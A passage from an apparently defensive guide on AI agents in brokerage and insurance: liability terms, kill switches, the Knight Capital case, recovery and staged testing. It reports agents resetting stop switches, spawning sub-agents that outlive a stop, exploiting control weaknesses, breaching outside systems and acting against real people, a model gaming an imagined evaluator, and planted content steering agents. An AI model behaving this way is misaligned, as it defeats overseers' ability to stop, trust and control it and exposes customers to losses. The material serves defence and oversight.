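Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* states, "You assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". Robinhood also says that it does not control, monitor or audit third-party agents. Coinbase likewise says that users direct all agent activity and assume the risk.

Banks are writing similar terms. Under Chase's agreement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorizes everything it does. Wells Fargo's new terms also treat every transaction an agent starts as authorized by the customer. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, described the consequence as "a liability transfer."

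Robinhood separately promises to reimburse eligible customers for direct losses from unauthorized activity. But under its *Security guarantee*, if a customer gives someone authority to trade, that person's trades may count as authorized. The guarantee doesn't mention AI agents, though Robinhood could easily apply the same reasoning to an agent the customer connected.

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) doesn't cover losses from bad trades, including those made by an agent, or from falling prices. It replaces missing cash and securities when a member broker fails, up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 for cash. Neither SIPC nor federal deposit insurance covers crypto held through Robinhood.

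| What goes wrong at Robinhood | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent misreads an instruction and buys the wrong stock | The customer |
| A planted article leads the agent to buy a worthless stock | The customer, unless the fraudster can be made to pay |
| The agent trades without approval although the setting was on | Open to dispute, because Robinhood's own control failed |
| A thief steals the customer's login, and no agent is involved | Robinhood, if the customer meets its conditions |
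| The broker fails and the customer's shares are missing | SIPC, up to its limits |

The customer would have the best argument in the third case. Robinhood's agreement for employees who tested the in-app agent made them responsible even if the approval setting didn't work. But the product was unfinished, and the same term would be much harder to defend against an ordinary customer who had relied on the setting.

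Some legal protections also apply whatever the contract says. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, limits what consumers can lose when someone moves money out of their bank account without authorization, and a bank can't make customers waive it. But a transfer generally counts as authorized if the customer gave account access to the person who made it and hadn't yet told the bank to stop that person's transfers. It is unclear how this applies to software that goes beyond its instructions. The rule also doesn't cover ordinary purchases and sales of securities, so it would rarely help with a bad trade.

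In June, House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman asked the SEC chair how the agency oversees agentic trading and set a July 31 deadline for the reply, Finder reported.

### How registration as an adviser changes the duties

In June 2026 Coinbase launched a separate service, Coinbase Advisor, an AI-powered investment adviser registered with the SEC, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Expands App With AI Investment Adviser and Developer Platform* (2026). Coinbase has wider duties in this service because a registered adviser owes its clients the fiduciary duty described earlier and can't avoid it with a general disclaimer.

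Suppose a retired customer asks for a low-risk portfolio and ends up with 80% of her savings in one crypto token. She has a much better claim against Coinbase if Coinbase Advisor recommended the token, because she could argue that the advice was not in her best interest. If her own agent bought it through Coinbase for Agents, Coinbase could answer that she chose the agent and directed the trade.

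If a registered adviser gives a customer suitable advice and the market falls, the customer still bears the loss. Registration also doesn't mean that the SEC has tested or endorsed the AI.

Robinhood Agents are harder to classify. Robinhood chooses which models to offer and supplies the tools, but its employee testing agreement stated that the agent was not an investment adviser and that the user directed the strategy. That description is reasonable when a customer tells the agent to buy $100 of a named stock after every 2% fall. It is less convincing when the customer asks the agent which stocks to buy, and a regulator might look at what the agent did instead of relying on the disclaimer.

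### Whether approval protects the customer

Requiring approval can protect a customer from an obvious mistake. Someone who asked for $300 of a stock will probably notice an order for $3,000. But customers aren't trained to review orders and may not recognize a bad one. In Yan's experiment, people asked to approve each action still let through roughly 40% of the unwanted ones.

At Robinhood, the customer takes on the risk by connecting the agent, whether approvals are on or off. This weakens some critics' argument that approval mainly moves liability to the customer. Approving an order does make it harder for the customer to argue later that the agent exceeded its authority, because the broker has a record of the customer agreeing to that exact trade. Most customers are still better off with approvals on, since preventing a loss is worth more than a weak claim to recover it.

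The broker's incentives are a more serious problem. The property insurer loses money when its handlers miss a wrong payment, so it has a reason to plant test errors and improve what handlers see. A broker has much less reason to check whether customers read the approval screen when the customers bear the losses. Making the broker pay when its limits fail, or when its screen misdescribes an order, would give it a direct reason to improve the limits and the screen.

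If the online adviser from the earlier examples let customers connect their own agents, it should keep those agents out of the accounts it manages. Suppose a customer's agent sells $5,000 of bonds in her $50,000 account and buys shares, raising the proportion in shares from 60% to 70%. The next day, the adviser's own agent would detect the change and reverse the trade. The two agents could repeat this indefinitely, and she would pay the trading costs and any tax each time. After one round, the adviser's limit on sales (20% of the account in 30 days) would send the next sale to a person, but only if the limit counted the outside agent's sales too.

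A separate account with its own small deposit avoids that conflict. The adviser could show the agent only that account, execute its orders of up to $100 without approval, and refuse any order that would take the day's total above $1,000. For larger orders within that limit, the adviser should ask for the customer's approval in its own app, not in the agent's chat, so that she sees the order exactly as the adviser received it.

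## Where to put kill switches, and what happens after a stop

A broker can disconnect a customer's agent but can't switch it off. A firm that runs its own agent can do both, and can also halt the agent's orders or payments at several points before they reach the market or the bank. A switch close to the agent causes little disruption but doesn't stop what the agent has already sent. A switch closer to the market or the bank can stop more of these orders and payments, but it also blocks valid ones.

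### Five places for a switch

| Place | What a stop prevents | What it misses | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's session | Further steps on one task | Other sessions, sub-agents and calls already sent | Any employee who supervises the agent |
| The agent's credentials | New calls under the agent's identity | Calls through a forgotten second login, and orders the broker has accepted | Security staff on duty |
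| The tool gateway | Calls to a chosen tool by every agent | Calls that take another route or have already passed | The operations manager on duty |
| The release of orders or payments | Money leaving, whether an agent, a person or other software asked for it | Denial letters, altered records and anything already released | The head of trading or the claims manager, and their deputies |
| The whole firm | All trading or all payments | Completed trades and payments | A named executive or deputy |

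Ending a session works when an agent has gone wrong on one case, for example by repeatedly asking a policyholder for the same photograph. It does little to stop a run across thousands of accounts, because the software that started the session will start the next one.

Revoking credentials cuts off every session at once, but only if the receiving systems check for revocation. Suppose the adviser gives its agent one 15-minute token for a whole run, and the order system checks only the expiry time. The agent could keep trading for up to 15 minutes after the security team revoked the token. With the single-account tokens described earlier, the adviser mainly has to stop issuing new ones. Revocation also stops the agent from cancelling its own waiting orders, so staff need a separate login to cancel them.

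The tool gateway, the software that passes tool calls to other systems, is the natural place for the policy engine. There the insurer can block payments by every agent and still let them open claim files. A stop at the release point also holds payments that passed the gateway earlier and are waiting in a queue. The insurer needs a similar hold on outgoing letters, because a wrongful denial moves no money and a payment switch would not stop it.

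A firm-wide stop also hurts customers unaffected by the fault, such as someone trying to sell in a falling market. That is a good reason to let only an executive order one, as long as the firm can reach that person or a deputy at any hour.

One person should be able to use each kill switch alone, but restarting the agent should require two people, because a mistaken stop usually causes a delay while a mistaken restart can repeat the original loss. In May 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised firms to decide who can stop an agent before deploying it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

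### Keeping the switch out of the agent's reach

A kill switch that only messages the agent to stop has the same weakness as a payment limit in a prompt. The agent may misread or lose the message, or not read it until it has finished its current step. The switch therefore has to work whether or not the agent follows instructions.

The kill switch has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. If it is a setting in a file the agent can edit, the agent might reset it while trying to clear what looks like an error. If the agent can start new processes, a sub-agent may keep running after the original agent stops. Both can happen because an agent keeps working towards its goal with the access it has, even if it isn't resisting being switched off.

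On August 20, 2026, the NCSC published interim advice on highly autonomous agents, which formal guidance will later replace. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, organizations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Stopping the agent's process may not be enough, so the NCSC also recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and cut communication between the agent and its model. Without its model, the agent can't write new tool calls, but calls already in a queue can still run.

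The NCSC also warned that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in the technical controls around them. It therefore recommended separating the agent, its supporting systems and the model where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. For the adviser, this means running the switch on different machines from the agent, with logins the agent has never had.

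The advice followed several incidents in which AI systems acted without authorization. In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). In an August statement, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that relying on detection after an incident would not be enough. The NCSC's advice is for organizations of every kind and doesn't settle what should happen to a half-finished trade when someone stops an agent.

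### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares, lost control of the software that sent its orders to exchanges. The software followed fixed rules and used no AI, so the case is evidence about stopping a fast system, not about how agents reason. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

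Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, and nobody retested the function. In July 2012, Knight installed new code to let its customers take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work. On that server the flag still switched on Power Peg, which now had no working counter.

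The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m., about 90 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began sending emails to Knight staff. The 97 emails named the order software and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want, and it had sold short another $3.15 billion, so it owed shares it didn't have. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10 million per minute of trading.

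Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up when the market opened. The account receiving them had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the software that sent orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large positions came from.

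Knight had no procedure for halting the software. Its technology staff looked for the fault while orders kept going out, and in one attempt to fix it they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. New orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too. A firm that responds to a faulty agent by restoring an earlier model or prompt, without first stopping the agent, takes a similar risk.

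An automatic limit would have worked far sooner. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so Knight would have passed its $2 million limit in about a second. Even a limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders in about 40 seconds. The positions may not have grown evenly, but the margin is wide enough that the conclusion would still hold. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it could have built one here.

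### What the trading rules require

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, less than two years earlier. It applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the broker as a whole, as well as apparent duplicates and orders with an erroneous price or size. The chief executive must certify the controls every year.

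The SEC's final rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires brokers to keep these controls under their "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A broker therefore can't rely on a customer's promise to stop a faulty agent. Under SEC staff guidance, the broker's surveillance staff must also receive trade reports immediately after execution.

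Knight paid $12 million, less than 3% of its trading loss, to settle the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The rule mainly covers blocking orders in advance and doesn't require a kill switch. But the SEC faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

The rule binds the online adviser's broker, not the adviser, unless the adviser is also a broker with market access. The broker's limits may be too loose to protect the adviser's customers. A limit high enough for a client with $5 billion under management could let through much of the $300 million of wrong sales in the price-feed example. So the adviser needs its own limit and kill switch.

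EU law explicitly requires investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading to have a kill switch. Under Article 12 in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it connects to. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Without that information, a firm would have to cancel all its orders to stop one faulty agent.

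ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's securities markets regulator, addresses whether one button has to cancel every order in every asset class. ESMA emphasized the result, that the firm can immediately cancel any or all outstanding orders at any or all venues. A stop that took an employee through six screens probably wouldn't count as immediate.

Cancelling waiting orders doesn't reverse executed trades or prevent a running agent from sending the same orders again. The firm should block new orders before cancelling the waiting ones.

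The EU also requires a switch outside the firm. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, a trading venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. These rules don't cover insurance claims, but the insurer could copy the idea by agreeing with its bank on a phone procedure for holding outgoing payments. Market-wide switches like those Breeden raised in her speech would add another layer, outside any one firm's control.

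Proposals to shut down frontier AI models concern a different kind of switch. In October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to prepare the country better for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells login software, said he hoped the government would consider AI kill switches in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the minister's announcement included no timetable and no new regulatory power.

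A legal power of that kind would apply to a developer's model, potentially for everyone who uses it. The adviser can build a switch for its own agent without any new law, whichever model the agent runs on. A model shutdown would still halt the adviser's agents mid-task, at a time the firm had not chosen. The adviser should be ready to recover from such a stop, which an ordinary outage at its supplier could also cause.

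### What a faster stop saves

Suppose the adviser updates its model portfolios and its agent rebalances all 100,000 accounts in two hours, or about 833 a minute. An error in the new targets makes the agent sell $1,000 too much in each account. Prices then rise 2%, so each error costs $20. These sales are spread evenly across the 12 approved funds, about $8.3 million in each, so none reaches the adviser's $10 million ceiling.

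| Time until the stop | Accounts affected | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 417 | $8,300 |
| 5 minutes | 4,200 | $83,000 |
| 16 minutes | 13,300 | $267,000 |
| 45 minutes, as at Knight | 37,500 | $750,000 |
| 2 hours, with no stop | 100,000 | $2 million |

Sixteen minutes would be a respectable time for people to stop a run. An employee might take five minutes to notice the problem, eight to find a manager with authority to act, and three to find and use the switch. Letting the employee stop the run without a manager's permission would save about $133,000. A better switch could save at most $50,000, because finding and using it takes only three of the sixteen minutes.

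The loss also depends on the kind of credential. If the agent held a single token for the whole run and the order system kept accepting it after it was revoked, the agent could reach another 12,500 accounts in the next 15 minutes and lose $250,000 more.

Experienced staff can also need longer than 16 minutes. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, discovered that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organizations, and it took about an hour to contain the incident. In the adviser's run, an hour would mean 50,000 accounts and $1 million. The institute's problem was more confusing than a bad target file, so the adviser's staff may not take as long, but a quick response can't be assumed.

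### Automatic triggers and false alarms

Nobody can reliably notice a fault, judge it and press a button within 30 seconds, so a stop that fast has to come from software that monitors the agent's output.

The European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading separates checks before an order goes out, alerts during trading and controls afterwards. A trigger can use all three. The adviser could stop the run when orders go out faster than planned, when the broker rejects an unusual number of them, or when the orders sent don't match the orders intended. The SEC noted that Knight lacked a check of this last kind.

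The comparison needs an independent source. If the adviser recalculates the first 400 trades with an old fixed formula but uses the same wrong targets, the two sets of trades will match. Comparing the new targets with last week's is more likely to expose the error. The agent should also pause if the monitoring data stops arriving or falls behind, because losses can build up before anyone sees them.

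Every trigger will sometimes stop a healthy run. If the adviser has a real fault once in five years and a trigger cuts the loss from $267,000 to $8,300, the trigger saves about $52,000 a year on average. If each false alarm costs $2,000 in staff time and delayed trades, the trigger breaks even at about 26 false alarms a year. But even five a year would mean 25 false alarms for each real fault, and staff who have dismissed two dozen may also dismiss the real one. Each alarm should therefore show the evidence behind it, such as ten sample accounts with their old and new targets.

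The insurer can estimate how often false alarms will occur before it sets a threshold. Its agent normally proposes to deny or reduce 10% of claims, so a batch of 100, which takes 72 minutes to arrive, should contain about ten such proposals. If the trigger fires at 15, chance will set it off once or twice a day. If it fires at 20, a false alarm will occur about once every 25 days. A fault that raised the rate to 30% would still set off the trigger at 20 in about 99% of batches.

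These figures assume that claims are independent, which isn't true in a cold week when hundreds of pipes freeze. The insurer could compare claims from the affected towns with those from elsewhere before deciding that the agent is at fault. If payments would face weaker checks while the agent is stopped, an outsider might also deliberately trigger a stop by filing many odd claims.

The NCSC has dealt with a similar problem in automated defence against hackers, where a protective action can itself disrupt the business. It advises estimating the risk of each action and automating the lowest-risk ones first, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. For the adviser, that would mean letting software pause new rebalances, which does little harm, while a person decides on a firm-wide stop. Pausing claim payments does more harm, so the insurer's trigger should send them to handlers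 instead of holding them all.

### How a stop can do harm

If the adviser halts the $3,000 rebalance from the earlier example after the agent sells the shares but before it buys the bonds, the customer holds 60% shares, 34% bonds and 6% cash, which is tolerable for a day. If the agent buys the bonds first and the halt comes before it sells the shares, the account may owe $3,000 at settlement with no cash to pay it.

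After a stop, the adviser could still let the second half of a rebalance finish if the first half has already executed. This works if the fault is elsewhere, for instance in another customer's account. If the targets are wrong, the second order would add to the error, so staff need to be able to turn this exception off.

For some customers, having cash by a certain date matters more than the allocation. If the customer buying a house in March is raising $20,000 through four equal weekly sales, a stop after the second leaves her with $10,000. The adviser needs a list of withdrawals and promised cash that staff can work through by hand.

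After a stop, unconfirmed payments are harder to handle than orders, because the insurer may not know whether they went through. Suppose the bank takes ten minutes to confirm each of the 1,000 payments the agent makes on a normal day. At any moment, about seven payments, worth $3,500, are awaiting confirmation. The insurer may pay twice if it sends them again after the stop, but some families may get nothing if it assumes the payments arrived. Each payment therefore needs its own reference number, so that the bank can reject duplicates and the insurer can ask what happened to it.

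A stop can also cause an insurer to break the law, because many states set deadlines for acknowledging a claim and for deciding or paying it, and those deadlines still apply while the agent is off. If an insurer receives 2,000 new claims a day, a three-day stop leaves 6,000 claims waiting. The insurer should keep a list of claims, sorted by legal deadline, in a system that stays available when the agent is off.

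### Stepping the agent down

A graduated stop reduces the agent's powers without removing them all. Both firms could use four steps:

| Step | Adviser's agent | Insurer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits | Rebalances only accounts more than ten points from target | Pays up to $250 without approval |
| Proposals only | A person approves every order | A handler approves every payment and denial |
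| Reading only | Lists accounts that have drifted | Opens files and collects documents |
| Off | No access | No access |

The insurer's 23 reviewers have a total of 138 productive hours a day. If the agent still prepares each case and a review takes eight minutes, they can decide about 1,035 of the day's 2,000 claims. If the agent is off and each claim takes 30 minutes from scratch, they can decide only 276. Limiting the agent to proposals therefore lets reviewers decide nearly four times as many claims as a full stop would.

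That advantage disappears if the agent is misreading the documents. The prepared file might describe a burst as a leak, so handlers would have to read the photographs and invoices themselves, which would take 30 minutes a claim again. The right step depends on what has failed. If a payment limit was wrong, the firm should tighten its limits. If a repair estimate was bad, the firm should restrict the agent to making proposals. If someone may have taken control of the agent, the firm should switch it off and revoke its credentials, because even an agent with only read access could leak customers' data.

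When nobody knows the cause, it is safer to step down too far and come back up later. The graduated steps do not replace the immediate halt that the NCSC recommends, which a firm may need at any moment.

#### Working without the agent

While the agent is off, the adviser can rebalance ordinary accounts with a simple fixed-rule program like those robo-advisers used before agents. The program needs its own copy of the last correct targets, or it will repeat the error that caused the stop. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), joint guidance from cyber agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, suggests considering alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks anyway, because they may carry less risk.

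No old program can judge whether a pipe burst suddenly, so the insurer has to fall back on people. They can handle only 276 claims a day, so they should start with families who can't use their homes and then take the claims closest to a legal deadline. Outside adjusters could add capacity, but only if the insurer has signed contracts and arranged logins before it needs them. The insurer's own handlers may get out of practice if they spend every day approving files that an agent prepared. Handling a few claims a week from scratch would prevent this.

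Staff also need a way to pay when the insurer has stopped all payments at the release point. The duty manager's emergency route must stay open to them, with two people approving each payment, and must be closed to every agent.

### Recovery after a stop

#### Reconciling the records

After a stop, the firm should first establish what happened, and the agent's account is weak evidence. The firm should compare what it intended, what it sent, and what the broker or bank completed. In the adviser's 16-minute example, this would separate accounts with a completed wrong sale from those with an order still waiting and those the run never reached. At Knight, one part of the order system had recorded that customers' orders were complete, but the software sending the orders never received that information.

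The logs have to remain intact after an agent is stopped. An employee who stops a faulty agent by deleting it may also delete the records that explain what went wrong. Turner reports that the NCSC recommends keeping transcripts of the agent's work alongside network and access logs, and making them impossible to alter where feasible.

#### Reversing trades and compensating customers

The adviser then has to correct 13,300 accounts. It can buy back what the agent wrongly sold, but only at the current price. It should work out the loss in each account separately because it owes its duty to each client. If half the customers lost $60 each and the other half gained $20 each, the average loss would be $20 and the net loss $267,000. But the adviser can't fairly use one group's gains to compensate the other, so compensation would cost about $400,000.

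The repair is also a large automated run, so it needs its own limits. The agent that caused the error shouldn't plan the correction, and the adviser should try it on a small group before applying it to every account. For some accounts, the cheapest remedy may be to leave the position alone and pay the customer the difference, especially where another sale would add tax.

Recovering a small overpayment may cost the insurer more than it brings in, and a demand for repayment is hard on someone who has already spent the money on repairs. The insurer might ask for money back only when the overpayment exceeds a set amount or when it suspects fraud.

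#### Reopening wrongly denied claims

The insurer should first review the cases of customers who received too little, without waiting for them to complain. Suppose its agent has mistaken burst pipes for leaks for ten working days, and the handlers, who rarely catch this error, approved the denials. At 200 denials or reductions a day, that is 2,000 decisions. If a quarter of them depended on the cause of a leak, the insurer has 500 to review. At 30 minutes each, the work would take 250 hours, or about 42 days of one reviewer's time. If the insurer waited for appeals and only 5% of those customers appealed, as Cigna expected of its patients, it would review only 25 of the 500 cases.

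A handler who had no part in the original decision should review each denial from the photographs and invoice. If a denial was wrong, the insurer should pay without asking the policyholder to apply again, and consider any further damage the delay caused, such as mold. It should also check open claims, because the agent may have entered the wrong cause in those files too.

#### Restarting in stages

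Before restarting, a firm has to fix the cause of the stop and look for similar problems. In October 2011, ten months before its controls collapsed, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight made changes aimed at that particular mistake, but the SEC criticized it for not asking more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any system.

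The firm should also clear the queue, because orders from before the stop are based on old prices and their approvals may have expired. The agent should prepare new requests from the firm's current records instead of resuming where it left off. The agent Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens after losing track of its wallet's contents during a restart.

The adviser might restart with 1,000 accounts, then 10,000, then the rest. If the same $20 error per account came back, it would cost $20,000 in the first stage and $200,000 in the second, so the first deserves the closest checking. The adviser should wait for each stage to settle and compare the results with the correct targets before two people approve the next. Turner notes that the NCSC suggests starting autonomous work in office hours, when more people can watch it, and extending it to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.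 Restarting in that order after a stop also makes sense.

The insurer also has a backlog to clear, which can trigger its daily payment ceiling. After three days without automatic payments, claims worth about $1.5 million are waiting. The ceiling is $600,000 and a normal day uses $500,000, which leaves $100,000 a day for the backlog, so clearing it would take 15 days. The claims manager could raise the ceiling for a few days, but that would also let any remaining fault do more damage. It would be safer for handlers to work through the backlog in batches, starting with the most urgent claims, while the agent handles new claims under the usual ceiling.

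## Testing the controls before launch and auditing them in use

A first launch requires at least as much caution as a restart, because the firm has no record yet of how its agent behaves with real money. Whoever approves the launch needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes and whether the controls stop them. These need separate tests, because a trial in which the agent never tries to overpay doesn't test the payment limit.

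### From past cases to full powers

DX Research Group advises firms to label every result with the setting that produced it, because a replay and a live trial answer different questions. A cautious launch has four stages:

| Stage | What the agent can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Replay past cases | Nothing outside the test | How it deals with a customer who answers back |
| Run beside staff | Read new cases and record proposals | Whether its orders and payments go through correctly |
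| Launch with small limits | Trade or pay small amounts | How it behaves with larger amounts and at full volume |
| Widen its powers | A little more at each step | How often very rare errors occur |

In a replay, the insurer should give the agent each old file as it stood on the day of the decision. Otherwise, the file may include information the original handler didn't have, such as the final repair bill. The original decision may also have been wrong, so a senior handler should settle any disagreement before the insurer counts it against the agent.

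When the agent runs beside staff, handlers shouldn't see its proposals, or they may copy them. Agents sometimes notice that a test is artificial, and using real, current claims also avoids this problem. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) reports that, during the development of a set of simulated banking tasks, a Gemini model split a $204 credit into two to satisfy an examiner it had imagined, reasoning that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions". The simulated customer lost nothing.

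The insurer might then let the agent pay up to $250 on each of 100 claims a day, which puts at most $25,000 a day at risk. Handlers would review every payment the next day, which would take about 13 hours of work. The adviser could start with 1,000 accounts.

The Financial Stability Board's June draft prefers thresholds that a firm sets before it sees any results. The insurer could write down these conditions for widening the agent's powers:

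- The agent has sent no payment to a wrong account and no denial without a handler's decision.
- Handlers found errors in no more than 2% of its payments.
- The controls refused every forbidden request in the latest test.
- The latest stop drill met its time limit.
- Staff can explain every difference between the log and the bank's records.

If the agent meets all the conditions, the insurer could raise either the limit to $500 or the volume to 500 claims a day. If the insurer did both at once, it wouldn't know which change caused any new problems. Someone who didn't build the agent should make the decision. If the agent later fails a condition, the insurer should reduce the agent's powers.

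Firms sometimes hold back a launch after testing. The draft describes a large bank that tested a machine-learning model for its trading business and found that it didn't consistently outperform the older, non-AI model. The training data also didn't represent the data the model would receive in use. The bank postponed the launch and kept the old model.

### What 3,000 clean cases prove

After 30 days at 100 claims a day, the insurer has 3,000 cases. Suppose none contains a harmful error, meaning a payment to the wrong account or a denial that no handler decided. At the 2% error rate assumed earlier, about 60 cases would still contain ordinary mistakes, such as a poor repair estimate.

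A clean record doesn't prove that the harmful error rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no error in 3,000 cases is (1 − p)^3,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. At 2,000 claims a day, a rate of 0.1% means two harmful errors a day. The true rate may be far lower, but this test can't rule out two a day. To lower the bound to one error a month, the insurer would need about 180,000 cases without a harmful error, which is all its claims for 90 days.

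Several things can make even the 0.1% too optimistic:

- Reviewers miss errors. If they would catch only 60% of harmful errors, the bound rises to 0.17%, or more than three a day.
- Cases may not be independent. If the 3,000 cases were really 300 claims that the agent handled ten times each, the bound could be as high as 1%, or 20 errors a day.
- Some kinds of claim are rare. If only 30 of the cases involved frozen pipes, the bound for frozen pipes is nearly 10%.
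- The trial covered only payments up to $250, so it is weak evidence about a $900 claim with a longer invoice.

For the worst errors, a fixed check such as the rule on payees' accounts is therefore better protection than a long clean record.

### How consistent agents are

Running the same case several times shows how consistently the agent reaches the same result. Researchers often report the share of tasks an agent completes on every one of several attempts, which can be far below its success rate on a single attempt.

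Rupawalla gave four recent models 50 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. In half the tasks the agent worked from one assignment, and in the other half a simulated colleague also supplied information and changed instructions.

| Model | One assignment: average attempt | One assignment: all eight | With a colleague: average attempt | With a colleague: all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 32% | 42.5% | 20% |
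| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42% | 24% | 44% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0% | 36.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34% | 4% | 36.5% | 0% |

If Sol had a 55% chance on every attempt at every task, it would complete all eight attempts less than 1% of the time. It actually did so 32% of the time, which means that it consistently completes some tasks and fails others. A firm can therefore give it only the work it does well. This is harder with Grok, which completed 22 of the 25 tasks with a colleague at least once, but none of them every time.

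The grading was strict, so the low scores overstate the danger to customers' money. In one task, nearly every attempt failed because the agent overwrote an old review note. But in another, agents charged a customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 attempts.

Other tests also found that scores fell over repeated runs. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), which covers construction finance, the best of three open-weight models fell from 67% on one run to 38% on five in a row. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested customer service at a simulated bank. The best model scored 25.5% on one run, and no model scored more than 13.4% on four. Those scores are out of date, since Artificial Analysis lists a top score of 51.3% on a later version of the test. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) found drops of up to 20% over repeated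 runs, also with older models.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over two years, running each one five times on every task. They found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. In their customer service test, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Many models handled technical faults well but gave different results when the researchers reworded a request, so a replay should include the same claim in several wordings.

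#### A test on insurance claims

*InsClaimBench* (2026) is closer to the insurer's work. It contains 3,780 motor, property and health claims, which an AI model wrote from real claim materials and insurance rules. The researchers changed selected facts in a claim and checked whether a model changed the right conclusions. The benchmark does not include repeated runs of identical claims.

The six models decided correctly whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48% to 73%. On a sample, human claims experts were right about 97% of the time on the decision and 96% on the amount. All six models were worst at identifying the event and its cause, such as whether a pipe burst or leaked slowly, and got this right 70% to 76% of the time.

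In 29% to 40% of the cases they had originally judged correctly, the models failed to reverse an intermediate conclusion, such as the cause of the loss, when a changed fact required it. Some payouts were also right even though the reasoning behind them was wrong. An insurer that scores only the final payment would miss those errors until one led to a wrong payment.

Several of the six models were smaller and cheaper, and all six read text without photographs, so an insurer shouldn't treat these figures as its own agent's error rate. But it can easily copy the method by taking 200 old claims, changing one sentence in the plumber's description of each, and checking whether the agent's decision changes to match.

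### When the evidence expires

Test results apply only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and access that was tested. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that each firm list in advance which changes invalidate its earlier evidence and which require only a partial retest. A new kind of high-consequence action, the removal of a critical control, or a model change that could alter the tested behavior would normally invalidate the evidence.

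After a model update, the 3,000 clean cases are evidence about a model the insurer no longer uses. The new model may be better on average and still fail on claims the old one handled well. The insurer should replay the same cases through the new model and have a person examine every case where the two models' results differ. If a supplier can update the model without notice, the insurer should ask for a fixed version or advance notice of updates.

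Giving an agent a new tool creates combinations of tools that nobody has tested. If a claims agent that reads emails gets a tool for correcting phone numbers, a fraudster's email could make it change the number that staff call to confirm bank details.

The claims can also change while the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent makes errors on 1% of ordinary claims and 10% of frozen-pipe claims. If frozen pipes are 1% of all claims, the overall error rate is about 1.1%. In a cold week when they reach 25%, the overall rate triples to about 3.3%. The insurer should therefore watch the mix of claims as well as the agent's results, and tighten the agent's limits when the mix moves outside the range the insurer tested.

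### Attacking each control

Testers should send forbidden requests directly to the policy engine and the payment system. If they only ask the agent to break a rule, the agent may decline, and they won't learn whether the software behind it would have blocked the request.

| Control | What the tester does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment limit | Requests $1,000.01 without approval | The engine holds it for a handler |
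| Payee rule | Requests a payment to an account on file for 29 days | The engine refuses it |
| Hourly ceiling | Sends two $1,000 payments at once when $58,500 of the $60,000 is used | Only one goes through |
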